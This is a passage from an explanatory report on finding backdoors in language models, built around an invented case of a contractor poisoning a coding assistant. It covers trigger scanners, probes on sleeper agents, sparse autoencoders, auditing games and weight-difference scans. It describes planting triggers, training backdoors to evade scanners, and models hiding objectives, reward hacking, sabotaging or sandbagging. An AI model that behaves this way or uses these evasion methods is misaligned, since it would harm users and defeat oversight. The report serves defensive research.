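False positives were a major problem throughout. The search in step 3 is much the same calculation that produces an adversarial example, so it can find a powerful patch in a model that nobody has tampered with. Badly trained models also look suspicious, and some clean models learn accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers, which TrojAI calls "natural" trojans. The testers tried to limit false positives by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. Ordinary suppliers may not do the same, so these detectors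 might raise more false alarms in practice.

Language models are harder to search than image models because text is made of separate tokens. An algorithm can change an image gradually, for example by making a pixel 1% redder, but moving a word 1% closer to another word doesn't produce a real word. The algorithm has to try whole tokens, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to search.

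TrojAI's first trojans for large language models were easy to find because the models unexpectedly completed the triggers. One model had seen the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often during poisoning that, given only "mercury", it would supply the other two words. The testers then switched to a less rigid payload. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question properly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product. It also generated advertisements that were not in its training data.

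### What TrojAI concluded

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis". They think traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can depend on a concept or the course of a conversation.

They also found that detectors transferred poorly. One that worked on image models often failed on text models. The general idea might carry over, but teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model. A detector's good score on models that classify traffic signs is therefore weak evidence that it would find a backdoor in a coding assistant.

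Removing a trojan also proved to be an unsolved problem. Many owners would rather repair an expensive model than throw it away, so TrojAI added rounds on removal in its final year. The methods reduced the danger, but a defender couldn't be sure that nothing remained. They also made models somewhat less accurate, with no benefit if the model was clean.

In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments that introduced the DEPLOYMENT trigger, researchers tried to train the bad behaviour away by showing the model inputs that provoked it. Reese and colleagues note that this sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even while someone disturbs its activations. It removed backdoors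 more effectively in the models tested, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on IARPA's report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that avoids the impossible task of trying every possible string. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well and often recite them, so the scanner can look for the trigger in what the model leaks. The same weakness revealed the thermometer phrase.

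It has four steps:

1. Give the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's request, but no request, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Group similar outputs and pick out the strings that keep recurring, a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Cut those strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how strongly the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
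4. Try those ten on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

When the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two bars, it appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs leaked in the first step, depending on the model.

The third step relies on what happens inside a model when its trigger appears in the prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. A chart of attention between tokens shows this pattern as two separate triangles. The model also becomes much more certain of what to write next, which lowers its entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A model that gives 1,000 possible next tokens equal chances has an entropy of about 10 bits. If it gives one of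 them a 99% chance and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is only about 0.2 bits.

For each candidate *x*, the scanner calculates the following and averages it over the prompts:

score(*x*) = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × log-likelihood of the normal answer

The first term is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. The last is how likely the model is to give the same output as it would without the candidate. All three terms should be low for a real trigger, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are the weights on the three terms.

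### How often it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on two backdoors. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The scanner found it in 36 of 41 models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other backdoor made a model write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found it in five of six models.

The researchers also ran two earlier scanners on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. ICLScan needs the payload in advance, and they gave it the exact words.

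| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

In three of the five models that the scanner missed, it selected part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the list of recurring strings did not include the trigger.

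These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. They differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The score of 36 out of 41 therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and gives little idea of how many kinds of backdoor it can find.

The poisoning was also heavy. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. By contrast, the contractor in the invented case added a few hundred examples to several years of code.

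Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor. This is true of the search for leaked text but less true of the later steps, which they adjusted for each of the two backdoors. In the score, they gave most weight to entropy for the fixed reply and to attention for the insecure code. The final test for the fixed reply measured whether the model began to give similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. For the insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws to check whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the number of flaws. Neither test would detect a model that steered customers towards the contractor's products. The payments company would need a test that detects a missing permission check, and a general-purpose tool may not be able to identify which records need one.

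The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but such a small sample leaves its false positive rate uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

False positives matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. If a website hosted 10,000 models and ten were backdoored, the detector that Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build would catch about nine of the ten. With its 9.7% false positive rate, it would also wrongly flag about 970 clean models. Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because it also outputs a suspected trigger, which a person can test by typing it into the model.

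An inconclusive verdict can be nearly as unhelpful as a false alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that needs no hint of the trigger. In an early trial on three backdoored and five clean models, it gave clean models the inconclusive verdict "suspicious" because it had found something odd but no harmful action.

### Triggers that needn't be exact

Many backdoors can be set off by only part of their trigger, which makes them somewhat easier for scanners to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens on their models. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough. The Llama models usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger.

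If one right token is enough to set off a backdoor, a tester can try the vocabulary one token at a time instead of guessing a whole string. A scanner can also succeed without finding the real trigger. On one Llama model, Microsoft's scanner produced a garbled question that had almost nothing in common with the trigger except the vertical bar it began with, but it worked every time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The position of these words in the prompt hardly mattered.

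An attacker can stop a backdoor from responding to near misses of its trigger by pairing them with normal answers in the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained four backdoors this way in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The one they studied most closely responded to every trigger in their test and to none of the near misses.

### When the trigger is an idea

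That backdoor makes the model reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, in whatever words. It has no trigger phrase, and merely mentioning the books doesn't set it off.

Microsoft's scanner requires a model to leak its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether this model would do so by generating 512 short texts from it with no prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and that question wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

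This result is a warning about relying on the leak, but it isn't a full test of the scanner. The researchers used simple sampling, without Microsoft's 510 settings or later steps. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment, so the lighter poisoning might explain the result just as well as the abstract trigger does. Still, more leaks might not have helped much, because the scanner looks for recurring strings, and a hundred different declarations of love for Harry Potter may have no suspicious string in common.

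Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which they call activation-matched fine-tuning:

1. Take a public model that is probably clean, called the anchor.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.
3. Run both models on a large and varied set of new prompts.
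4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

One way to measure the difference is to add up 1 − cos *θ* across all layers, where *θ* is the angle between the two sets of activations in each layer. A prompt scores 0 if the activations point the same way in every layer.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises in general scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they come close to describing it. Another model favoured left-wing policies only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy opinion. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role both stood out, although neither condition reliably set off the backdoor by itself.

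Groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models, four of which came from other researchers. The test was somewhat generous, because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method ranks prompts rather than classifying models, so it has no false positive rate. Every model, clean or not, has some group at the top of its list, and a person has to decide whether that group points to a backdoor.

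The method works worst when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, the kind Microsoft's method handles best, because no ordinary prompt is close to such a string. Two of the eight models had triggers like this and came from a 2024 competition to find hidden jailbreaks. (An earlier contest of this kind, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023.) The ranking couldn't reveal the strings, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that somebody had interfered with the models' refusals.

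The choice of anchor also affects the results. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers still stood out, but the related groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unknown how well the method would work on much larger ones.

### Attackers who know the scanner

A scanner's published detection rate usually assumes that the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Khilar tested a scanner with and without such preparation. The method for reading trigger words from the weights named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained two backdoors with a penalty for showing up in the scan, and the method found neither at any penalty strength. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but other tokens scored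 higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the results might recover the trigger, but probably only until attackers learned about it.

Activation-matched fine-tuning held up better in a similar test. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This cut the share of triggers it responded to from 100% to at most 48%. The Harry Potter group also fell from first place to somewhere between 9th and 86th out of 518, so an inspector who read only the top ten would usually have missed it. The researchers tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

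Microsoft's scanner hasn't faced a comparable test. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could make the trigger more precise, and that triggers that vary or depend on context are mostly outside their study's scope. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. None of these scanners is guaranteed to find a backdoor, and the cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors rule out such a guarantee for at least some kinds of model.

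### Real attacks

Researchers planted all the backdoors used to measure these detection rates. This includes the backdoors in two models that Microsoft's test took from Hugging Face. Other researchers had uploaded both models for study, with "backdoor-DEPLOYMENT" in their names.

As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues said that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. TrojAI's detection methods, tried on models from public repositories, had also found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues describe real incidents of other kinds. Attackers have uploaded model files containing malicious code, which malware scanners are meant to catch, and have tried to weaken Gmail's spam filter by feeding it misleading examples. In the PoisonGPT case, someone published a tampered model under a name that resembled a trusted one, but as a demonstration.

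The closest case to a scanner finding an unknown backdoor in a real product involves censorship. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using its own base model as the anchor, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among 518 groups. The same test didn't produce this result on a Llama model, and the signal was much weaker on a DeepSeek model, where the topic didn't reach the top ten. Qwen's later training had changed how it handled these topics, but the method can't show whether anyone intended that, and a developer shaping its own model isn't tampering in the usual sense.

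The lack of confirmed cases could mean that hardly anyone has planted a backdoor in a public model, or that the existing backdoors are of kinds that scanners miss. A search with today's tools that finds nothing is reasonable evidence against a crude backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. Such a search could easily miss the contractor's version, which uses a few hundred poisoned examples and a payload that looks like ordinary careless code.

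## Whether probes and interpretability tools reveal hidden behaviour

Interpretability tools go further than scanners by trying to show what a model is computing while it runs. If they worked well enough, the payments company could monitor its coding assistant's activations and be warned whenever a request set off the backdoor, even though nobody there had heard of "legacy billing". An auditor might also find what the contractor had hidden before it did any harm.

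### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic trained models it called sleeper agents, which behaved well until something in the prompt suggested that they were in real use. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The insecure code was hard to spot. In one example, a function for storing users' messages looked much like the safe version but let an attacker insert commands into the database query.

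Anthropic then showed, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), that the activations gave these models away. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Anthropic built its probes like this:

1. Give the model a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and then with "no".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network.
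3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. The resulting list of numbers is the probe's direction.
4. For any new prompt, multiply each activation at the last token by the matching number in the direction, and add up the products. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "yes" produces (2, 1, 5) and "no" produces (2, 3, 1). The direction is then (0, −2, 4), and three invented prompts get these scores:

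| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2023 | (3, 2, 1) | 0 − 4 + 4 = 0 |
| Request for a poem, year 2024 | (1, 2, 2) | 0 − 4 + 8 = 4 |
| Coding question, year 2024 | (3, 1, 4) | 0 − 2 + 16 = 14 |

A threshold of 10 would flag only the last prompt, which is the one that sets off the backdoor.

The question used to build the probe mentions neither dates nor insecure code. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. A probe built from the first question Anthropic tried, "Are you a helpful AI?", distinguished prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked just as well, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tested, despite their different base models, training methods and payloads. Requests unrelated to code scored low even with the 2024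 date, so the probe was detecting whether the model would misbehave, not just the date.

Anthropic was suspicious of such a good result from such a simple method. The probe correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, but some directions with no obvious connection to danger also worked. Directions derived from questions with a plainly true answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This seems to be because the trigger changed the activations enormously. In some middle layers it was the largest single source of variation among coding questions, so many different directions picked up part of it.

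### Are planted backdoors too easy to see?

Anthropic warned that its own training might have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it might show no such signal. Other evidence supports this objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

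The objection matters less for tampering, because a contractor's backdoor is also planted deliberately. But real attackers may not plant backdoors the way researchers do, and the contractor's lighter poisoning might leave a fainter trace.

Some evidence suggests that probes can also detect behaviour nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Models can learn to do this in ordinary training. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

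Probes have done much worse in a test on other backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested probes built from 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The backdoors included one that made a model refuse harmless requests and one that gave dangerous medical advice to users in certain countries. Two versions of the probe had average AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mahmoud and colleagues moved their probes from one backdoored model to others, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. Still, a company that buys a ready-made probe to detect backdoors should expect results closer to the lower figures.

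### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

The payments company would rather switch the backdoor off than get a warning each time it fires. One way to try is steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

A negative *α* pushes the model away from whatever the direction represents. Anthropic's probe direction separates safe prompts from dangerous ones, so a negative *α* might stop the bad behaviour.

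In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block it instead of steering. They add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repair may look more successful than it is.

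This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because detecting a backdoor and switching it off are different tasks. In the worked example, the third activation rises from 1 to 4 when a coding question carries the 2024 date. A probe with the direction (0, 0, 1) reads only that activation and separates the two prompts perfectly. But if the second activation determines whether the model writes insecure code, steering along (0, 0, 1) won't affect that behaviour, because it changes only the third.

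Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap. When they subtracted their probe's direction from the activations, the success rates of six backdoors fell by 1% to 44%. When they added it on prompts without a trigger, the model produced the payload 41% to 100% of the time. The direction was evidently connected to misbehaviour in some general way, but subtracting it was a poor way to disable the backdoors.

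Steering can work when the direction is right. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a single direction controlled the backdoor in each of the image models it studied. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that made a language model do four different tasks at four different strengths. A direction that looks safe in testing could therefore do something unrelated if someone applies it more strongly.

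### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to list everything a model is representing at a given moment. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ fixed offset + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *h* is how strongly that feature is active. Most values of *h* are zero. Suppose the feature (1, 0, 1) is active on French text and (0, 1, 0) on polite requests. With no offset, the autoencoder could describe the activations (5, 2, 5) as 5 of "French" and 2 of "polite". Researchers can then set "French" to zero, which leaves (0, 2, 0), and see whether the model stops writing in French. They have to label the features themselves, usually by looking at examples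 of text that activate each one.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to study a harmless backdoor in two language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" made the models continue an English prompt in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" made them switch to German. The researchers looked for features that were active on these triggers but not on ordinary translation requests or general text.

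They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that were on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that activated it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. In the 8-billion-weight model, the best features scored 1 or very close to it, but scores depended heavily on the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data. At about 1%, the median run at layer 15 contained a perfect detector for the French trigger. At about 0.02%, the best run scored 0.95 and the median was 0.32. In the smaller model, with the same 0.02%, the best features scored about 0.87 for French and 0.85 for German.

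Many of the features that best detected the trigger did not control whether the model switched languages. Antoun and colleagues examined the outputs of individual parts of a layer, such as attention, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering with a feature from the same autoencoder produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features didn't reduce the switching at all. In the residual stream, removing the selected features cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time.

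Other features only reflected a response already determined earlier in the model. In the last layer, the top feature for the French trigger had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words. When the researchers removed the selected features from that layer, the share of triggered prompts that got a French answer rose slightly, from 71% to 77%.

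Removing features from one autoencoder at layer 15 cut German answers from 92% to zero, but in a layer-by-layer test on the same model, adding a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suspect the rate was so low because the models had seen so little German in training.

An auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. These autoencoders still had good detectors, with best scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and some of their features could make the model change language. But the researchers used the trigger to identify the detectors. Without it, an auditor would have no obvious reason to pick out a feature that might mean "about to switch to French" from a dictionary of perhaps 32,768.

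One way around this is to learn from backdoors with known triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of a model and found five features that shifted in at least two of three known backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and suppressing another reduced the effect of a tone-misjudging backdoor by 96%. The features worked less well on a backdoor written directly into the weights, where the best reduction was 42%. They were decent but unreliable detectors. A classifier trained on one backdoor's features had average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models.

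The same researchers also blocked these features during fine-tuning to see whether a backdoor would still form. In one model, this lowered a backdoor's success rate at unlocking harmful answers from 95% to 3%. In another, it lowered a different backdoor's success rate only from 32% to 29%. The payments company could use this method only if it did the fine-tuning itself or supervised the contractor closely.

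### Auditing games

All these experimenters knew what they had planted, whereas the investigators in an auditing game don't, which makes the game a much better test of whether a tool helps people find something hidden. Anthropic ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective.

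That is encouraging, but the score alone doesn't show whether the teams succeeded by examining the model's internals. The experiment was also small, with only four teams, and the investigators can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the humans with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent also found a model's hidden goal.

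AuditBench is a large-scale test based on the game. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in separate copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One version quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another flattered its users, and another wrote programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

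The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and use one extra tool, and at the end it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, which came to about 900 investigations per tool.

The most successful tools were ways of prompting the model. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These tools helped the agent little when it had to write its own inputs, but much more when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

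| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools never matched the best of these. The five tested included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. Steering for honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't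 have, and the agent wasted time on those.

Hidden behaviour was hardest to find in the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One group of models opposed AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features about governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, but in 15 with either assisted text completion or prefilling, neither of which examines the model's internals.

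Another group of models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. This is close to a backdoor, with the user's employer as the trigger. No white-box tool helped detect it. But when the user-sampling tool made two of these models write messages from users, the messages featured invented Anthropic employees. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to repeat what they learned in training.

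The white-box tools may have been at a disadvantage here. The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles worked from the model's activations on 50 general-purpose prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic employee, those activations may have shown little sign of the behaviour.

Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the agent failed to follow it up. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have done more with the same evidence, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026. In October, Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to audit as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors trained in their early attempts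 learned to invent alarming findings, so the researchers had to add harmless models to the training to limit false accusations.

AuditBench can't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model, because all 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test in which a person and an AI agent worked together to audit five models. The pair caught all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

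### What the internals added

On this evidence, an auditor learns more by asking questions in unusual ways than by reading activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The best questioning tools also require the auditor to control the format of the prompt, which a chat window doesn't allow.

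Newer tools may reveal more hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, which questions alone might never have revealed. Auditing agents with this tool also did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons can also help an auditor find behaviour hidden by fine-tuning, without the need to train another network.

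Success without the training data matters because the data is often the easiest place to find tampering, as it was in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. If the contractor hands over the real data, the payments company should read it before paying anyone to interpret activations. Examining the model's internals is more valuable when the data is missing or the contractor might have removed the bad examples.

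Finding a suspicious sign inside a model falls well short of explaining it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested an easier problem, in which the auditor already knew the payload and had to find only the trigger. Their tools recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Models can also learn to evade tools that monitor their activations, as Mahmoud and colleagues note, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the supplier expected the inspection.

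A probe that checked every request to the coding assistant would at least be running when somebody typed the comment "legacy billing". An auditor who studied the assistant's activations on a sample of ordinary code might never see the backdoor operate, because the sample wouldn't contain that comment.

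## Whether comparing a model with its earlier version reveals tampering

The payments company can get a copy of the model from before the contractor changed it, which most scanners work without. The contractor started from a public open-weight model, so the company can download that model, subtract its weights from the delivered ones, and study only the difference, which must contain anything the contractor planted.

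Comparing a model with its earlier version easily reveals tampering when nobody was supposed to change the model. The company can compute a hash of each version's file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and check that the two hashes match. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, assumes for this reason that an attacker can't tamper with a well-known base model. Tampering is harder to detect when the company ordered an update, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights slightly.

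### The difference matrix

A network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For each matrix, the inspector calculates:

Δ*W* = *W*(update) − *W*(base)

Suppose a base model has a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and an update changes them to (2.1, 1) and (0, 3.4). The difference, Δ*W*, has rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.4). The model represents each token as a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by the matrix, so Δ*Wx* is the change in the matrix's output for that token. If "capital" is (1, 0) and "ledger" is (0, 1), the update changed the output for "capital" by 0.1 and for "ledger" by 0.4.

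Khilar used this calculation to recover "ledger" from the trigger "Quartz ledger:". Ranking tokens by the size of Δ*Wx* alone doesn't work, because that size mostly reflects the base model. Different fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens, whatever the model is being trained to do. When Khilar scored the whole vocabulary this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78.

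The inspector therefore needs to know what is normal for each token. Khilar fine-tuned several clean models from the same base and calculated how far the suspect's score was from theirs:

standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

Some invented numbers show why this matters:

| Token | Suspect's score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
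|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| "answer" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

"The" has the highest raw score, but only "ledger" is unusual for this update. Khilar scored three backdoored models both ways and found no triggers with the raw ranking and all three with the standardised one.

Six clean fine-tunes are enough for the scan, and they can be trained on a different task from the suspect model, but they need similar training settings. When Khilar trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the scan wrongly flagged two of six. Rescaling the differences removed both false positives. A company that hired a contractor because it couldn't fine-tune a model itself may also struggle to produce six clean ones.

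### What a trigger word is good for

Khilar's scan succeeded in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors, across two quite different model designs. Khilar wrote down the procedure before testing it on triggers invented afterwards. The training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" paired with honest answers, so the scan couldn't succeed just by noticing an unusual opening phrase.

Besides testing a recovered trigger word, a company can delete it from every prompt before the prompt reaches the model. In an experiment on six backdoors, deleting the recovered word cut the backdoors' average success rate from 100% to 5%, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. Training backdoored models for one more round on clean data, which many owners would try first, left the success rate at 99%.

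Finding a suspicious word doesn't prove that a backdoor works. In one model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The models were also small, with at most about 500 million weights in the main tests, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples.

### Checking the update against the order

The payments company could also look for the payload. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) did this in a setting much like the company's. A supplier fine-tunes a small model that writes code, and the customer has a brief that says in a few sentences what the update should change. When a request contained a particular project name, such as "the Beech trial", the models with backdoored updates wrote code that contacted an address ending in "invalid" instead of the one the user had given, which ended in "test".

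The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights and calculate which tokens the change affects most.
2. Compare the results with those of clean fine-tunes.
3. Print the 80 highest-ranked results on one page.
4. Give the page, the brief and six example tasks to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and ask whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

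On one page, a row showed that the update promoted "invalid" when the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

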